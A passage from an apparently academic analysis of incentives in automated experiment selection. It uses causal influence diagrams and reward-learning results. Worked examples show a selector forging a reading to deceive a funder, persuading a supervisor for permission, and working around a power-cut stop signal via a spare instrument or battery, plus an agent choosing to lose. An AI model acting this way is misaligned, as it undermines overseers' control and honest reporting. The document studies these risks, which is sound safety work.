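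The laboratory that starts at 0.9 and uses its ordinary instrument expects a "yes" with probability 0.74, which would raise its belief to 0.973, and a "no" with probability 0.26, which would lower it to 0.692. Weighted by probability, the rise and the fall cancel exactly. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states the general rule that every expectation of evidence comes with an equal and opposite expectation of counterevidence. Over any series of experiments, a consistent Bayesian's beliefs about a fixed target form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is always its current value. The forged "1" in the previous section could push the register towards a favoured answer only because the register used the wrong error rate.

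An information score, however, rewards the size of a change in belief, regardless of its direction. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measures movement as the squared change in a probability p and uncertainty as p(1 − p), and proves that a Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For example, if a reading will move the laboratory's belief from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability, the average change is zero. The squared change is 0.09 in either case, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.16.

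Their example uses two coin tosses and the belief that both will come up heads. This belief starts at 1/4, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the belief rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty. If uncertainty is instead measured by entropy and movement by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected movement is exactly the expected information gain. A selector can therefore raise its score by making large swings more likely while the martingale property still holds.

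A changeable target creates a second gap, because P(T) depends on the design. If a nurse hands the patient the pill and watches them swallow it, the probability that the patient takes it rises to nearly 1 before any test. A consistent Bayesian correctly expects this rise. The three steps still hold once the selector has chosen the design, but they don't limit how much the choice itself changes P(T).

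Consistency also has to be tested empirically. Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more belief movement than uncertainty reduction in a panel of more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tests AI agents for predictable updates and excess movement. Passing such tests would make an agent's beliefs more trustworthy but would not weaken its incentive to change the target.

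### One graph, opposite manipulations

Suppose the patient takes the pill with probability 0.9 if left alone. The selector can do nothing, tell the patient to toss a coin and take the pill only on heads, or send the nurse. The patient follows instructions, and a blood test then shows whether they took the pill.

One possible score is the information gained by the test, H(θ | ξ) − E[H(θ | y, ξ)]. Another rewards low final uncertainty and uses only the second term, −E[H(θ | y, ξ)]. In bits:

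| Design | Uncertainty before the test | Gained, error-free test | Left, error-free test | Gained, 20% error | Left, 20% error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the habit alone | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.364 |
| Coin toss | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.722 |
| Nurse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin scores best on information gained, because it makes the target random and so leaves a full bit for the test to reveal. The nurse, who makes the target constant, scores best on low final uncertainty if the test has any error. If the test is error-free, all three designs tie on that score. Both scores come from the same register, so the nodes and arrows are identical, and the graph admits a control incentive on the target in both cases. The graph doesn't show that one selector would randomise the patient's behaviour while the other would fix it.

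The bit gained from the coin is information about the coin, not about what the patient usually does. A selector scored on information about a fixed target ignores such noise, just as the agent scored that way in an *AIXIjs* demonstration ignored a tile that emitted random signals. The coin design makes the noise part of the target, so this scoring no longer leads the selector to ignore it.

The direction of the manipulation can also depend on the point from which the score measures the fall in uncertainty. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Reward* (2020) defines information gain as the entropy before an action minus the expected entropy after the next observation. For the pill, the entropy before the action is 0.469 bits whichever design the selector picks, so this information-gain score ranks the designs in the same order as a score for low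 final uncertainty. With a 20% error rate, the nurse scores 0.469, leaving the habit alone scores 0.105, and the coin scores −0.253. The two baselines agree when the target is fixed, so a designer can overlook the difference until someone applies the same code to a patient.

Researchers have trained agents on both kinds of objective. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) rewards an agent for low entropy in the states it visits. The agent learns to gather information about its surroundings and to control moving objects, which makes the future more predictable. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) sets two policies against each other in one environment. The first earns reward by leaving the second in surprising situations, and the second earns reward by recovering from them.

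### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses a closely related problem, in which an agent learns its reward function while acting to maximise it. In the paper's running example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1, so the child gets more reward if the parent says "banker".

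A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent merely discovers those facts. Write R for a reward function, μ for a possible environment and h for the full history of actions and observations. The condition is that some fixed P(R | μ) satisfies

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ.

A process is unriggable if, from every point in the history, the average reward function that the agent ends up with is the same under every policy. Otherwise, it is riggable.

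The child's situation can have any of these properties, depending on what the parents would say:

- If the parents always agree, and either answer is equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent independently gives either answer with equal probability, the process is unriggable, because the child ends up with an even chance of each career whoever it asks. The process is still influenceable. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent settles the career.
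- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks its reward function by picking a parent.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable by the martingale argument, because an agent that only discovers facts cannot expect to shift its belief about them. A weaker converse also holds. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible environments, that has the same average reward function after every history, so an agent that maximises expected reward behaves identically under both.

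The construction can require strange reward functions. For the child whose parents answer independently, it assigns "3/2 banker minus 1/2 doctor" if both parents would say "banker", "3/2 doctor minus 1/2 banker" if both would say "doctor", and "1/2 banker plus 1/2 doctor" if they would disagree. If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the two possible reward functions average to plain "banker". The child behaves as before, but the facts it now discovers are about rewards that nobody intended.

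An agent can reverse what it learns even when the learning process is unriggable. In the paper's chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its reward function normally rewards it for winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours. Each reward function has probability 1/2 with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. Losing is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap, which rewards it for losing, and then loses on purpose.

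An agent with a riggable learning process can even choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it then gets 9 points, whereas asking the father would give it 1. Yet asking the father would have been better under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice.

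### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a 4 × 3 grid. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point, and the mother is two squares east. Money is directly north and a stethoscope directly south. The money is worth 10 under the banker reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The agent gets a parent's answer by entering that parent's square. Until it has asked one of them, it weights the two functions equally.

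They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual one, for which the correct reward function is whatever the mother would say if asked. Both learned by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The agents explored at random 10% of the time, and each episode lasted at most ten steps. The researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times. The table lists the values of the policies the agents learned:

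| What the parents would say | Learning process | Standard agent's policy | Its own valuation | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | riggable | asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | riggable | asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Four combinations, equally likely | unriggable but influenceable | asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
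| Both agree, either answer equally likely | uninfluenceable | asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows the mother's answer but walks over to ask her anyway, because only hearing the answer changes its reward function. In the second, it refuses to ask because either parent would say "doctor", and not asking keeps half of its weight on the valuable money. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, which leads to the wrong result whenever the mother would have answered differently.

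The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because the researchers defined the mother's answer as correct. If they had chosen the father's answer, the standard agent in the third row would have earned the full 5.2. The second row is harder to attribute to this choice, because both parents give the same answer there and the agent still avoids it.

### From reward functions to targets

In the selector's diagram, a target is uninfluenceable if no directed path leads to it from the decision. It is riggable if such a path exists and some design changes the target's probability, as the coin and the nurse do. It is unriggable but influenceable if the path exists and every design leaves the probability unchanged. The last two cases look the same in the graph because they differ only in their numerical probabilities.

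A selector can still gain by manipulating an unriggable target. Suppose the patient takes the pill half the time, and the laboratory can find out only by asking, which gives a wrong answer 20% of the time. Asking scores 0.278 bits. If the selector instead has the patient toss a coin on camera to decide whether to take the pill, the probability of taking it is still 1/2, but the recording scores 1 bit. The selector has replaced the target with one that is easier to measure, much as the chess agent replaced the goal of winning with the goal of losing.

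The comparison with reward learning does not extend to what the agent gains from an answer. The child does better if the answer is "banker", but an information score does not favour any answer. The information gain would be the same if the patient reversed their habit and took the pill exactly when they would have skipped it. Unlike the gridworld agent, a one-step selector also has no reason to avoid a free reading, because the expected gain from a reading is never negative under a correct model.

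The partial converse fails for selectors too. It works for reward because an agent's expected reward depends only on the average reward function, whereas an information score depends on the whole distribution over reward functions. In the independent-parents example, the mother's answer resolves 1 bit of uncertainty between "banker" and "doctor". The equivalent uninfluenceable process has three possible reward functions with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, or 1.5 bits of uncertainty. Her answer leaves two of them equally likely, so it yields only 0.5 bits. A selector would therefore score the two processes differently, even though a reward maximiser would treat them alike.

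### Fixing the target in advance

Armstrong and colleagues recommend uninfluenceable learning processes but acknowledge a serious difficulty in designing them. A process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so its designers must settle a great deal beforehand, even what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Laboratories face the same problem because scientists often revise a hypothesis after seeing early results. If the selector's experiments can affect that revision, the revised target is downstream of its decisions.

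Their counterfactual construction is a partial reply. They imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. If the function was written an hour ago, the agent cannot influence it. If it is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write it itself. If it is what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write in the envelope but gains nothing by doing so. Formally, the designers choose a default policy, and the reward function is the one the original learning process would have produced under that policy. This construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

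For the patient, the target becomes whether they would have taken the pill if the selector had left their habit alone. The earlier habit still affects this target, but the selector's decision does not. With the 20% error rate, leaving the habit alone now scores 0.105 bits. The coin and the nurse score 0, because under either one the patient's actual behaviour gives no information about what they would otherwise have done. The graph still admits a control incentive on the actual behaviour, because that behaviour is evidence about the target, and the selector now gains by preserving that evidence.

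The construction needs a default policy and a model of what would have happened under it. Carroll and colleagues examine a similar approach, which judges a system by the preferences people would have had without it. They present this as an improvement on using people's initial preferences, which can lock those preferences in after a person has good reason to change them. But under this approach, the system doesn't help people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway. It can also still influence people in unwanted ways. For example, it could push a man who longs to be a poet into that life to satisfy his original wish, even though he would hate it once he had it.

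A laboratory testing a coaching programme for patients who forget their pills has a similar problem. It wants to know about the habits the programme produces, which the counterfactual target leaves out. It could instead target the programme's average effect on such patients, which is a fact about how people respond and does not depend on which experiment the selector picks. But it would have to specify the programme, the patients and the measure of success before the first experiment.

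## What changes when later experiments count

A one-step selector's score ends with the current experiment, so leaving the laboratory better equipped for the next one does not raise it. A campaign-level selector's score also depends on later results, which its first decision can affect through the equipment, the budget and the people who approve the work. A carry-over variable is one that an experiment can change and that affects a later experiment. From here on, the target is again a fixed fact, so every new incentive comes from the length of the series.

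### The information in a series

The chain rule for mutual information splits the total information of a series into one term per experiment:

I(θ; y₁, …, yₙ | π) = E[I(θ; y₁ | ξ₁)] + E[I(θ; y₂ | ξ₂, h₁)] + … + E[I(θ; yₙ | ξₙ, hₙ₋₁)].

Each term is the expected gain from one result given the history before it, averaged over the histories that the policy π produces. The rule follows from writing each term as a fall in expected entropy. The first term is the starting entropy minus the entropy after one result, the second is the entropy after one result minus the entropy after two, and so on. The intermediate entropies cancel, leaving the starting entropy minus the final entropy. *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (2022) gives the proof for policies that may choose designs at random. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) extends the total to experiments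 whose results depend on earlier ones, as when equipment carries over.

The terms generally differ from what each experiment would score alone, as *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (2011) shows for a pair of experiments. The laboratory's two ordinary readings would score 0.556 bits in total if counted separately, but the series yields 0.461. The difference, 0.096 bits when calculated from unrounded values, is the information the first reading gives about the second. A series can also yield more than the sum of the separate scores. In the sealed-code example, the assay and the code score 0 bits each but 1 bit together, because both depend on which vial contains the compound.

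The policy affects every term of the sum. The first design determines the first term directly and also changes the histories and equipment on which later terms depend. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) recommends maximising the total because the policy can then account for the long-term effects of its decisions. These include effects on budgets and supervisors, if the selector's model contains them.

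A selector that maximises the sum of its rewards is campaign-level, not greedy, even if it is rewarded after each experiment. Shen and Huan (2021), in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, compare rewarding a series of experiments once at the end, for all the information gained, with rewarding each experiment as it finishes, for the information it added. They prove that every policy has the same expected total reward under both schemes. The proof assumes that results follow the selector's own model and that later rewards count in full.

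### The two-experiment diagram

The diagram for two successive experiments has nine nodes and nineteen arrows. It leaves out the first experiment's apparatus state, which has the same role as before.

- target → past record → first decision
- target → first result
- target → second result
- first decision → first result → belief register → score
- first decision → carry-over → second decision → second result → belief register
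- first result → carry-over → second result
- past record → second decision
- first decision → second decision
- first result → second decision
- past record → belief register
- first decision → belief register
- second decision → belief register

The score is now the fall in the register's entropy over both experiments. The carry-over node stands for everything that lasts from the first experiment to the second, apart from the recorded data. An arrow runs from the first result to this node because a result can change what happens next, for instance by persuading a funder to pay for more work.

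Statisticians who plan series of experiments already use a variable like this. Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, describe a campaign by a state with two parts. The belief state is the current probability distribution over the target, and the physical state contains any other variables that matter for later decisions, including carry-over variables. The physical state is deterministic, so their formulation would need to be extended to include a permission that a supervisor grants only with some probability.

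### Back to a single decision

The path criterion for control incentives applies to diagrams with one decision, and this diagram has two. There are two ways to reduce it.

The first is to treat the whole policy as one decision, which the selector makes before the campaign begins. The two designs then become chance nodes that follow the chosen rule. The graph admits a control incentive on the carry-over variable because it contains the path policy → first design → carry-over → second result → belief register → score. This reduction covers every possible policy, but it does not separate what the selector could gain through the first design from what it could gain through the second. It also turns the first result from an observation into an ordinary chance node, so the reduced graph cannot show whether the selector would benefit from seeing that result before choosing the second design.

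The other way is to fix the rule for the second decision and analyse only the first. The answer can then depend on the rule. In the sealed-code example, running the assay first is worthless if the rule is to take an ordinary reading next, but it contributes to a gain of 1 bit if the rule is to open the code.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) distinguishes whether an incentive at one decision is present under every optimal policy, some optimal policy, every policy, or at least one policy. In its example, two decisions each set one digit of a combination lock, and the reward is 1 if both digits are 9. If the first digit is 9, the second decision has a control incentive on its own digit. If the first digit is 8, the second decision cannot open the lock, so it has no such incentive. The incentive is therefore present under every optimal policy but not under every policy.

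These distinctions don't matter for ruling incentives out. Carey proves that one can turn every decision except the one of interest into a chance node and then apply the single-decision criterion. If the graph lacks the path that the criterion looks for, the incentive is absent in all four senses. Finding the path establishes only that the incentive could arise under some rule for the other decisions. For example, a selector that never used the better instrument at the second step would gain nothing from permission to use it.

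*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how to tell whether the selector could gain from observing something, for a large class of diagrams with several decisions. A diagram is soluble if one can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules the earlier decisions followed. A diagram is always soluble when the decision-maker remembers its earlier decisions and everything it observed before making them. To apply the criterion, one removes the information links from useless observations one at a time, because removing one link can make another useless. An observation of a chance node can have value exactly when its link remains at the end.

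The proof is harder than for one decision because a later decision can make the information available at an earlier one unnecessary. Suppose the score is 1 when the final decision matches a coin. If the agent can see the coin at both decisions, it can ignore it at the first. Van Merwijk and colleagues handle this by constructing cases in which the agent scores best only if its later decision passes on what it chose at the first. In the two-experiment diagram, the link from the first result to the second decision survives, so the selector can benefit from seeing that result before it chooses the second design. Van Merwijk and colleagues leave control incentives in such diagrams to future work, a gap that the four-way distinction in the thesis partly fills.

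A laboratory that loses data between experiments may fall outside this class. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which the first decision is made knowing the result of a coin flip, the second is made knowing only the first decision, and the score is 1 if the second decision matches the coin. The best policy uses the first decision to signal the result, so it always scores 1. Without knowledge of the first decision, the second would match the coin only half the time. Similarly, if a laboratory deleted its raw data but kept a log of designs, a campaign-level selector could gain by choosing a design partly for the information its log entry would give to later choices. The general criterion for diagrams of this sort is still unproved.

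### What lies between the first decision and the score

When the carry-over node is split into its parts, each part has its own path. The table shows each path up to the second result, and from there the path continues to the belief register and the score.

| Node | Path from the first decision | How the first decision might raise the later score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later apparatus | first decision → later apparatus → second result | recalibrate the instrument |
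| Budget | first decision → budget → second decision → second result | choose a cheap experiment and save money for a larger one |
| Permission | first decision → permission → second decision → second result | win approval for a better instrument |
| Continuation | first decision → first result → continuation → second result | produce a result that persuades a funder to go on |
| Second decision | first decision → first result → second decision → second result | learn which experiment to run next |
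| Second result | first decision → later apparatus → second result | any of the above |

The graph admits a control incentive on every node in the table. Some of these incentives are the reason to plan a series, since a good campaign maintains its instruments and saves money for the decisive test. The paths through permission and continuation include other people's decisions about what the selector may do. An order to stop can also be an input to the selector's second decision, in which case the selector might respond to the order as well as try to influence it.

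These paths do not depend on the selector's ability to adapt. A batch selector chooses every design before the first result comes in, so it cannot adapt, but it can still plan to win permission at the first step and use the better instrument at the second. Huan and Marzouk describe batch design as lacking feedback and greedy design as ignoring future effects. Only the greedy limitation removes the gain from influencing permission.

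### Calibrating the instrument

Suppose the laboratory has two steps and starts with a probability of 1/2. At each step it can either take a reading at a 20% error rate or recalibrate, which produces no reading but cuts the error rate to 5% from then on. In the one-step analysis, recalibration was part of a design that also included a reading. Here it takes up a whole step, so its benefit comes only from the later experiment.

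One ordinary reading gives 0.278 bits, and two give 0.461 bits in total. Calibrating first gives 0 bits at the first step, but the reading at the second step then gives 0.714. The greedy selector compares only the first-step gains, 0.278 and 0, so it takes a reading. The campaign-level selector compares the two-step totals, 0.461 and 0.714, so it calibrates. Here, calibrating first gives more information than two ordinary readings if it brings the error rate below about 12%.

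The greedy selector gives calibration no credit because the score covers only the target. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) likewise separates target parameters from nuisance parameters, which affect the results but are not of interest in themselves. An instrument's unknown bias is a nuisance parameter. A test on a sample of known composition reveals the bias but nothing about the target, so under a target-only score the test has value only through later experiments. If the score included nuisance parameters, a greedy selector could gain bits from that test immediately, but it could also gain them by continuing to study the instrument after more precision no longer helped with the target.

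### Persuading a supervisor

This variant replaces the later apparatus with a supervisor's permission. The usual instrument is available only at the first step. At the second step, the laboratory can use a better instrument with a 5% error rate, but only if a supervisor agrees. The selector can spend the first step either taking an ordinary reading or persuading the supervisor, which raises the probability of agreement from 0.3 to 0.9. If the supervisor refuses, there is no second reading.

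Huan and Marzouk solve such problems by working backwards. They first find the best expected score from each state that the laboratory could be in before the last experiment. They then choose the earlier design that maximises its own immediate gain plus the expected score from the state it leads to. The possible states before the second step are:

| Laboratory's probability | Supervisor's answer | Expected gain at the second step |
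| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2, after persuasion | yes | 0.714 |
| 0.8 or 0.2, after a reading | yes | 0.492 |
| any | no | 0 |

The better instrument yields less information after an ordinary reading because the reading has already removed some of the uncertainty. Taking the reading first therefore gives 0.278 + 0.3 × 0.492 = 0.426 bits, while persuading the supervisor first gives 0.9 × 0.714 = 0.642 bits. The campaign-level selector therefore starts with persuasion. The greedy selector starts with the reading, since persuasion gives no information about the target, and then uses the better instrument if the supervisor agrees without being persuaded.

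The same calculation applies to obstacles other than a supervisor. If the better instrument were waiting for a spare part, and spending the first step chasing the supplier raised the probability of the part arriving in time from 0.3 to 0.9, the graph and the figures would be the same. A laboratory might want the selector to chase the supplier but not to try to persuade the supervisor, and the information score does not reflect that preference. As with the questioning of the volunteer, honest and dishonest methods of persuasion also score the same if they work equally often.

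### False results in a longer series

A selector that plans with the register's own correct model has no reason to forge a result if it counts only the next experiment, but it may have one if it counts later experiments too and the forgery deceives someone else. For example, a funder might pay for a second experiment with the 5% instrument only if the first reading is "yes", without knowing that the selector can force the usual instrument to print "1".

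An honest first reading yields 0.278 bits and has an even chance of securing the second experiment, which would add 0.492 bits, so the expected total is 0.278 + 0.5 × 0.492 = 0.524 bits. A forced "1" yields nothing at the first step but always secures the second experiment, which then yields 0.714 bits. The selector therefore does better by deceiving the funder, even though the register is accurate throughout. If the second experiment used only the 20% instrument, an honest reading would give the higher total, 0.369 bits compared with 0.278.

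The register itself may also count a forged reading as honest. In the earlier example with a starting probability of 0.9, a forged "1" reduced the register's entropy by 0.417 bits, while an honest reading reduced it by 0.298 on average. If the laboratory schedules a second, honest reading as a check, the total reduction is 0.406 bits with an honest first reading and 0.400 with a forged one. Forging narrowly loses its advantage because the check sometimes contradicts the forged reading and raises the entropy again.

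The selector does even better if it forges the first reading and gets the check cancelled, because it then keeps the full 0.417 bits. Here it gains by ending the campaign early, whereas the selector with the funder gained by keeping it going. Both incentives run through continuation, and their paths look the same in the diagram.

### How strong the incentive is

In the permission example, persuading the supervisor is better than taking a reading first only if it raises the probability of agreement above 0.426 / 0.714, or about 0.60. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 would give an expected 0.357 bits, less than the 0.426 bits from taking a reading first. The diagram is the same whether or not the probability exceeds this threshold.

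The formal definition of a control incentive requires only a difference in expected score, so it does not mark the threshold either. Suppose persuasion would raise the probability to 0.5, so the selector takes a reading. Combining that reading with the permission that persuasion would have secured gives 0.278 + 0.5 × 0.492 = 0.524 bits, which differs from 0.426. The control incentive is therefore present, although the selector would lose more than it gained by acting on it.

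What Carey calls intent does change at the threshold. Under one version of the concept, the selector intends its effect on permission if a policy it rejected would have done at least as well with the chosen policy's permission. When persuasion reaches 0.9, the selector persuades. Taking a reading with that same permission would have scored 0.721 bits, more than persuasion's 0.642. Persuasion is therefore the better choice because of its effect on permission, and the selector intends that effect. When persuasion reaches only 0.5, the selector takes the reading. Persuasion with the unimproved permission would have scored 0.214, far below the reading's 0.426, so by this test the selector does not intend to influence the supervisor. The graphical criterion for intent is the same as for a control incentive, so the two cases can be distinguished only by their numbers.

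Many features of the laboratory can move the threshold:

| Change to the example | Persuasion pays if it raises permission above |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.60 |
| Persuasion costs the equivalent of 0.1 bits | 0.74 |
| Information at the second step counts for 80% | 0.69 |
| The usual instrument is available after a refusal | 0.63 |
| Permission covers two later readings | 0.53 |
| The supervisor would agree with probability 0.1 anyway | 0.46 |
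| The supervisor would agree with probability 0.9 anyway | no level is high enough |

The selector has more to gain from persuading a supervisor who rarely agrees. If the supervisor would agree more than about 89% of the time without persuasion, the selector has no reason to use a step on it. A laboratory could therefore make persuasion less attractive by approving more requests, but this would weaken the supervision that requiring permission was meant to provide.

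Penalising persuasion is a more direct remedy. Huan and Marzouk let each experiment carry its own reward or penalty, which typically reflects money or time. In this example, a penalty above 0.217 bits would deter persuasion by a selector that could raise the probability to 0.9, and one above 0.288 bits would deter it even if it always succeeded. The laboratory has to decide how much money or time is worth one bit, and recognise persuasion when it happens. A penalty that deters persuasion when the permission covers one later reading may be too low when it covers many.

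Discounting has a similar effect. If information at the second step counts for less than about 56% of information at the first, raising the probability to 0.9 no longer improves the selector's score. This holds only if the discount applies to each experiment's share of the reward separately. If the selector receives a single reward at the end, a discount reduces every policy's score by the same proportion, so the best choice doesn't change. The two reward schemes that Shen and Huan proved equivalent are therefore no longer equivalent when later rewards are discounted.

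A longer horizon instead lowers the threshold, which falls towards 0.49 as the permission covers more readings. It does not fall further because an ordinary first reading always contributes something and the supervisor may agree without persuasion. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) describes the greedy rule as the full planning sum cut off after one step, which avoids the rapid growth in computation that longer plans require. A sum cut off after two steps still includes the second result in the score, so the path through permission remains. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a survey, adds that the greedy rule suits laboratories that do not know how many experiments they will run. A campaign-level selector in such a laboratory would have to guess the number, and too high a guess would make it overestimate the value of persuasion.

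None of the changes in the table removes the path, but how often a path brings a real incentive is an open question. Carey suggests that a mathematical proof might settle it, similar to an existing result that variables connected in a graph are almost always statistically dependent. The permission example fits this pattern, since the control incentive on permission vanishes only if persuasion leaves the supervisor's probability at exactly 0.3.

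To reveal the path through the supervisor, a diagram must also include the gains from later experiments, not just the number the selector calculates at each step. After working backwards, a campaign-level selector can store the expected later gains in a table and, at each step, choose the design with the highest immediate gain plus stored value. A diagram of that calculation alone would run from the decision straight to the total, with no path through the supervisor. Carey makes the same point about Q-learning, the trial-and-error method behind the parent-and-child gridworld. The graph admits a control incentive on the future state of the environment if one draws the whole learner as the agent, but not if one draws only the inner function that picks the highest estimated value. The program behaves the same way in both cases. In the permission example, a selector using stored values would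 persuade the supervisor even though it scores one design at a time, because persuasion has a total of 0.642, all of it stored value, while an ordinary reading has a total of 0.426, most of it immediate gain.

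## What the selector responds to: data, instructions and stop signals

A supervisor's order to stop works only if it changes what the selector does next. This effect falls under response incentives, whereas the control incentive on permission concerns the selector's influence on its supervisor. A laboratory wants some response incentives, because its selector should react to data as well as to orders.

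### From the data to the decision

The test for a response incentive is to delete the links from nonrequisite observations and then look for a directed path from the variable to the decision.

Carey and colleagues explain that a variable can have a response incentive if the decision-maker has both the ability and the interest to respond to it. In their example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online, which affects attendance and test results. The number of graduate students in the class can have a response incentive because the lecturer knows it and it affects attendance. The reviews of a recent paper cannot, because they don't affect the test, and neither can student illness, which does affect it but which the lecturer cannot know about in advance.

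In the one-step diagram, the selector observes only the past record, and this observation is requisite. The path target → past record → decision therefore remains, so the graph admits a response incentive on the target.

Suppose the laboratory starts at a probability of 1/2, takes one reading with its usual instrument and then chooses between two tests. The confirming test shows "yes" half the time if the hypothesis is true and never if it is false. The refuting test shows "no" half the time if the hypothesis is false and never if it is true. After a "yes" reading, the probability is 0.8, and the refuting test scores 0.269 bits against 0.171 for the confirming one. After a "no", the figures are reversed, so every optimal policy changes its test with the reading. If the hypothesis had been false and the instrument had made no error, the reading would have been "no" and the selector would have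 chosen the other test, so it responds to the target even though it never sees it. This response is part of doing science well, since a selector that always ran the same test would average only 0.220 bits.

Suppose instead that the selector can see the target directly, because it has found the answer in an unblinded file that the register does not use. The register is still at 1/2. The selector can then run the confirming test when the hypothesis is true and the refuting test when it is false, which raises the expected fall in the register's entropy from 0.311 to 0.541 bits. But the expected log score against the truth drops from 0.311 to 0.208, because the register is updated as though the choice of test were independent of the answer.

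### Three stop signals

Now let the supervisor issue an instruction to stop before the selector chooses a design. The instruction becomes a second observation, and whether it is requisite depends on its other connections:

| Stop instruction | Arrows added to the diagram | One-step selector | Campaign-level selector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory, with no information about any result | instruction → decision | not requisite | not requisite |
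| Physically blocks the run | instruction → decision; instruction → result | requisite | requisite |
| Advisory, but predicts later permission | supervisor's attitude → instruction → first decision; supervisor's attitude → permission → second result | not requisite | requisite |

When instructions are purely advisory, no path leads from the instruction to the score except through the decision, which the selector already knows. The link from the instruction to the decision therefore disappears, and at least one optimal policy ignores the instruction. That policy runs the usual instrument and scores 0.278 bits, whereas stopping scores 0. The same is true if the supervisor reacts only to the past record, since the selector has the record too. Other optimal policies may respond to the instruction where doing so does not lower the score, as with the smudged printout.

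An advisory instruction can still carry information about the result. If the supervisor says "stop" because the usual instrument has broken and now errs half the time, the fault affects both the instruction and the result, which makes the instruction requisite. A selector with a spare instrument would then have reason to switch to it, provided the register also allows for the fault. If the register keeps using the 20% error rate, the broken instrument still scores 0.278 bits, and the selector has no reason to switch.

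A physical block could be a relay that cuts the mains power to the usual instrument. The path instruction → result → belief register → score is then open, so even a greedy selector can have a response incentive on the instruction. Whether it does depends on which other experiments can still run. If the relay stops every experiment, all designs score 0, so a policy that keeps requesting the usual instrument does as well as any other.

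The last row of the table concerns a supervisor whose caution affects both the current instruction and a later permission. A greedy selector is scored before the permission matters. For a campaign-level selector whose rule for the second experiment is held fixed, the instruction is evidence about the supervisor's caution and therefore about the second result.

Suppose a supervisor who says "stop" will later approve the better instrument with probability 0.1, and one who says nothing will approve it with probability 0.8. As before, the selector can spend the first step on an ordinary reading or on persuasion, which raises the probability to 0.9. If the supervisor says nothing, the selector takes the reading, which is worth 0.671 bits against 0.642 for persuasion. After "stop", the reading is worth only 0.327 bits, so the selector instead persuades the supervisor who gave the order.

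### Obeying, switching and working around

Everitt and colleagues note that an incentive to respond to a shutdown button may be desirable, so that a system shuts down when asked. But the definition of a response incentive requires only that the decision change, and says nothing about how. In the relay example, suppose the laboratory also has a second instrument with a 30% error rate, and that the usual instrument can run on a battery, which adds noise and raises its error rate to 25%. Once the supervisor has cut the power, the options are:

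| Response to the instruction | Expected gain in bits |
| --- | --- |
| Stop | 0 |
| Request the usual instrument anyway | 0 |
| Switch to the second instrument | 0.119 |
| Run the usual instrument on the battery | 0.189 |

If the laboratory removes the battery, the selector works around the block by switching to the second instrument. The response incentive is present and the graph is the same whether or not the supervisor intended this switch.

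A selector can also defeat the relay without a response incentive. If the battery added no noise, a policy that always used it would score 0.278 bits with or without an instruction. That policy would be optimal and would never react to the supervisor, who would lose control of the instrument before giving any instruction.

Obeying a stop instruction can be the best response for a campaign-level selector. Suppose that ignoring an advisory "stop" leaves the chance of later permission at 0.1, while obeying raises it to 0.9. Obeying then scores 0.642 bits, the same as persuasion, and ignoring the instruction scores 0.327. The selector stops because stopping makes it more likely to be allowed a better experiment later. If obeying raised the chance of permission only to 0.4, it would score 0.285 bits and the selector would carry on. The selector would also carry on at the last experiment of any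 campaign, because there would be no later permission to gain. Compliance earlier in the campaign is therefore weak evidence about what the selector will do at the end.

### Facts that have nothing to do with the target

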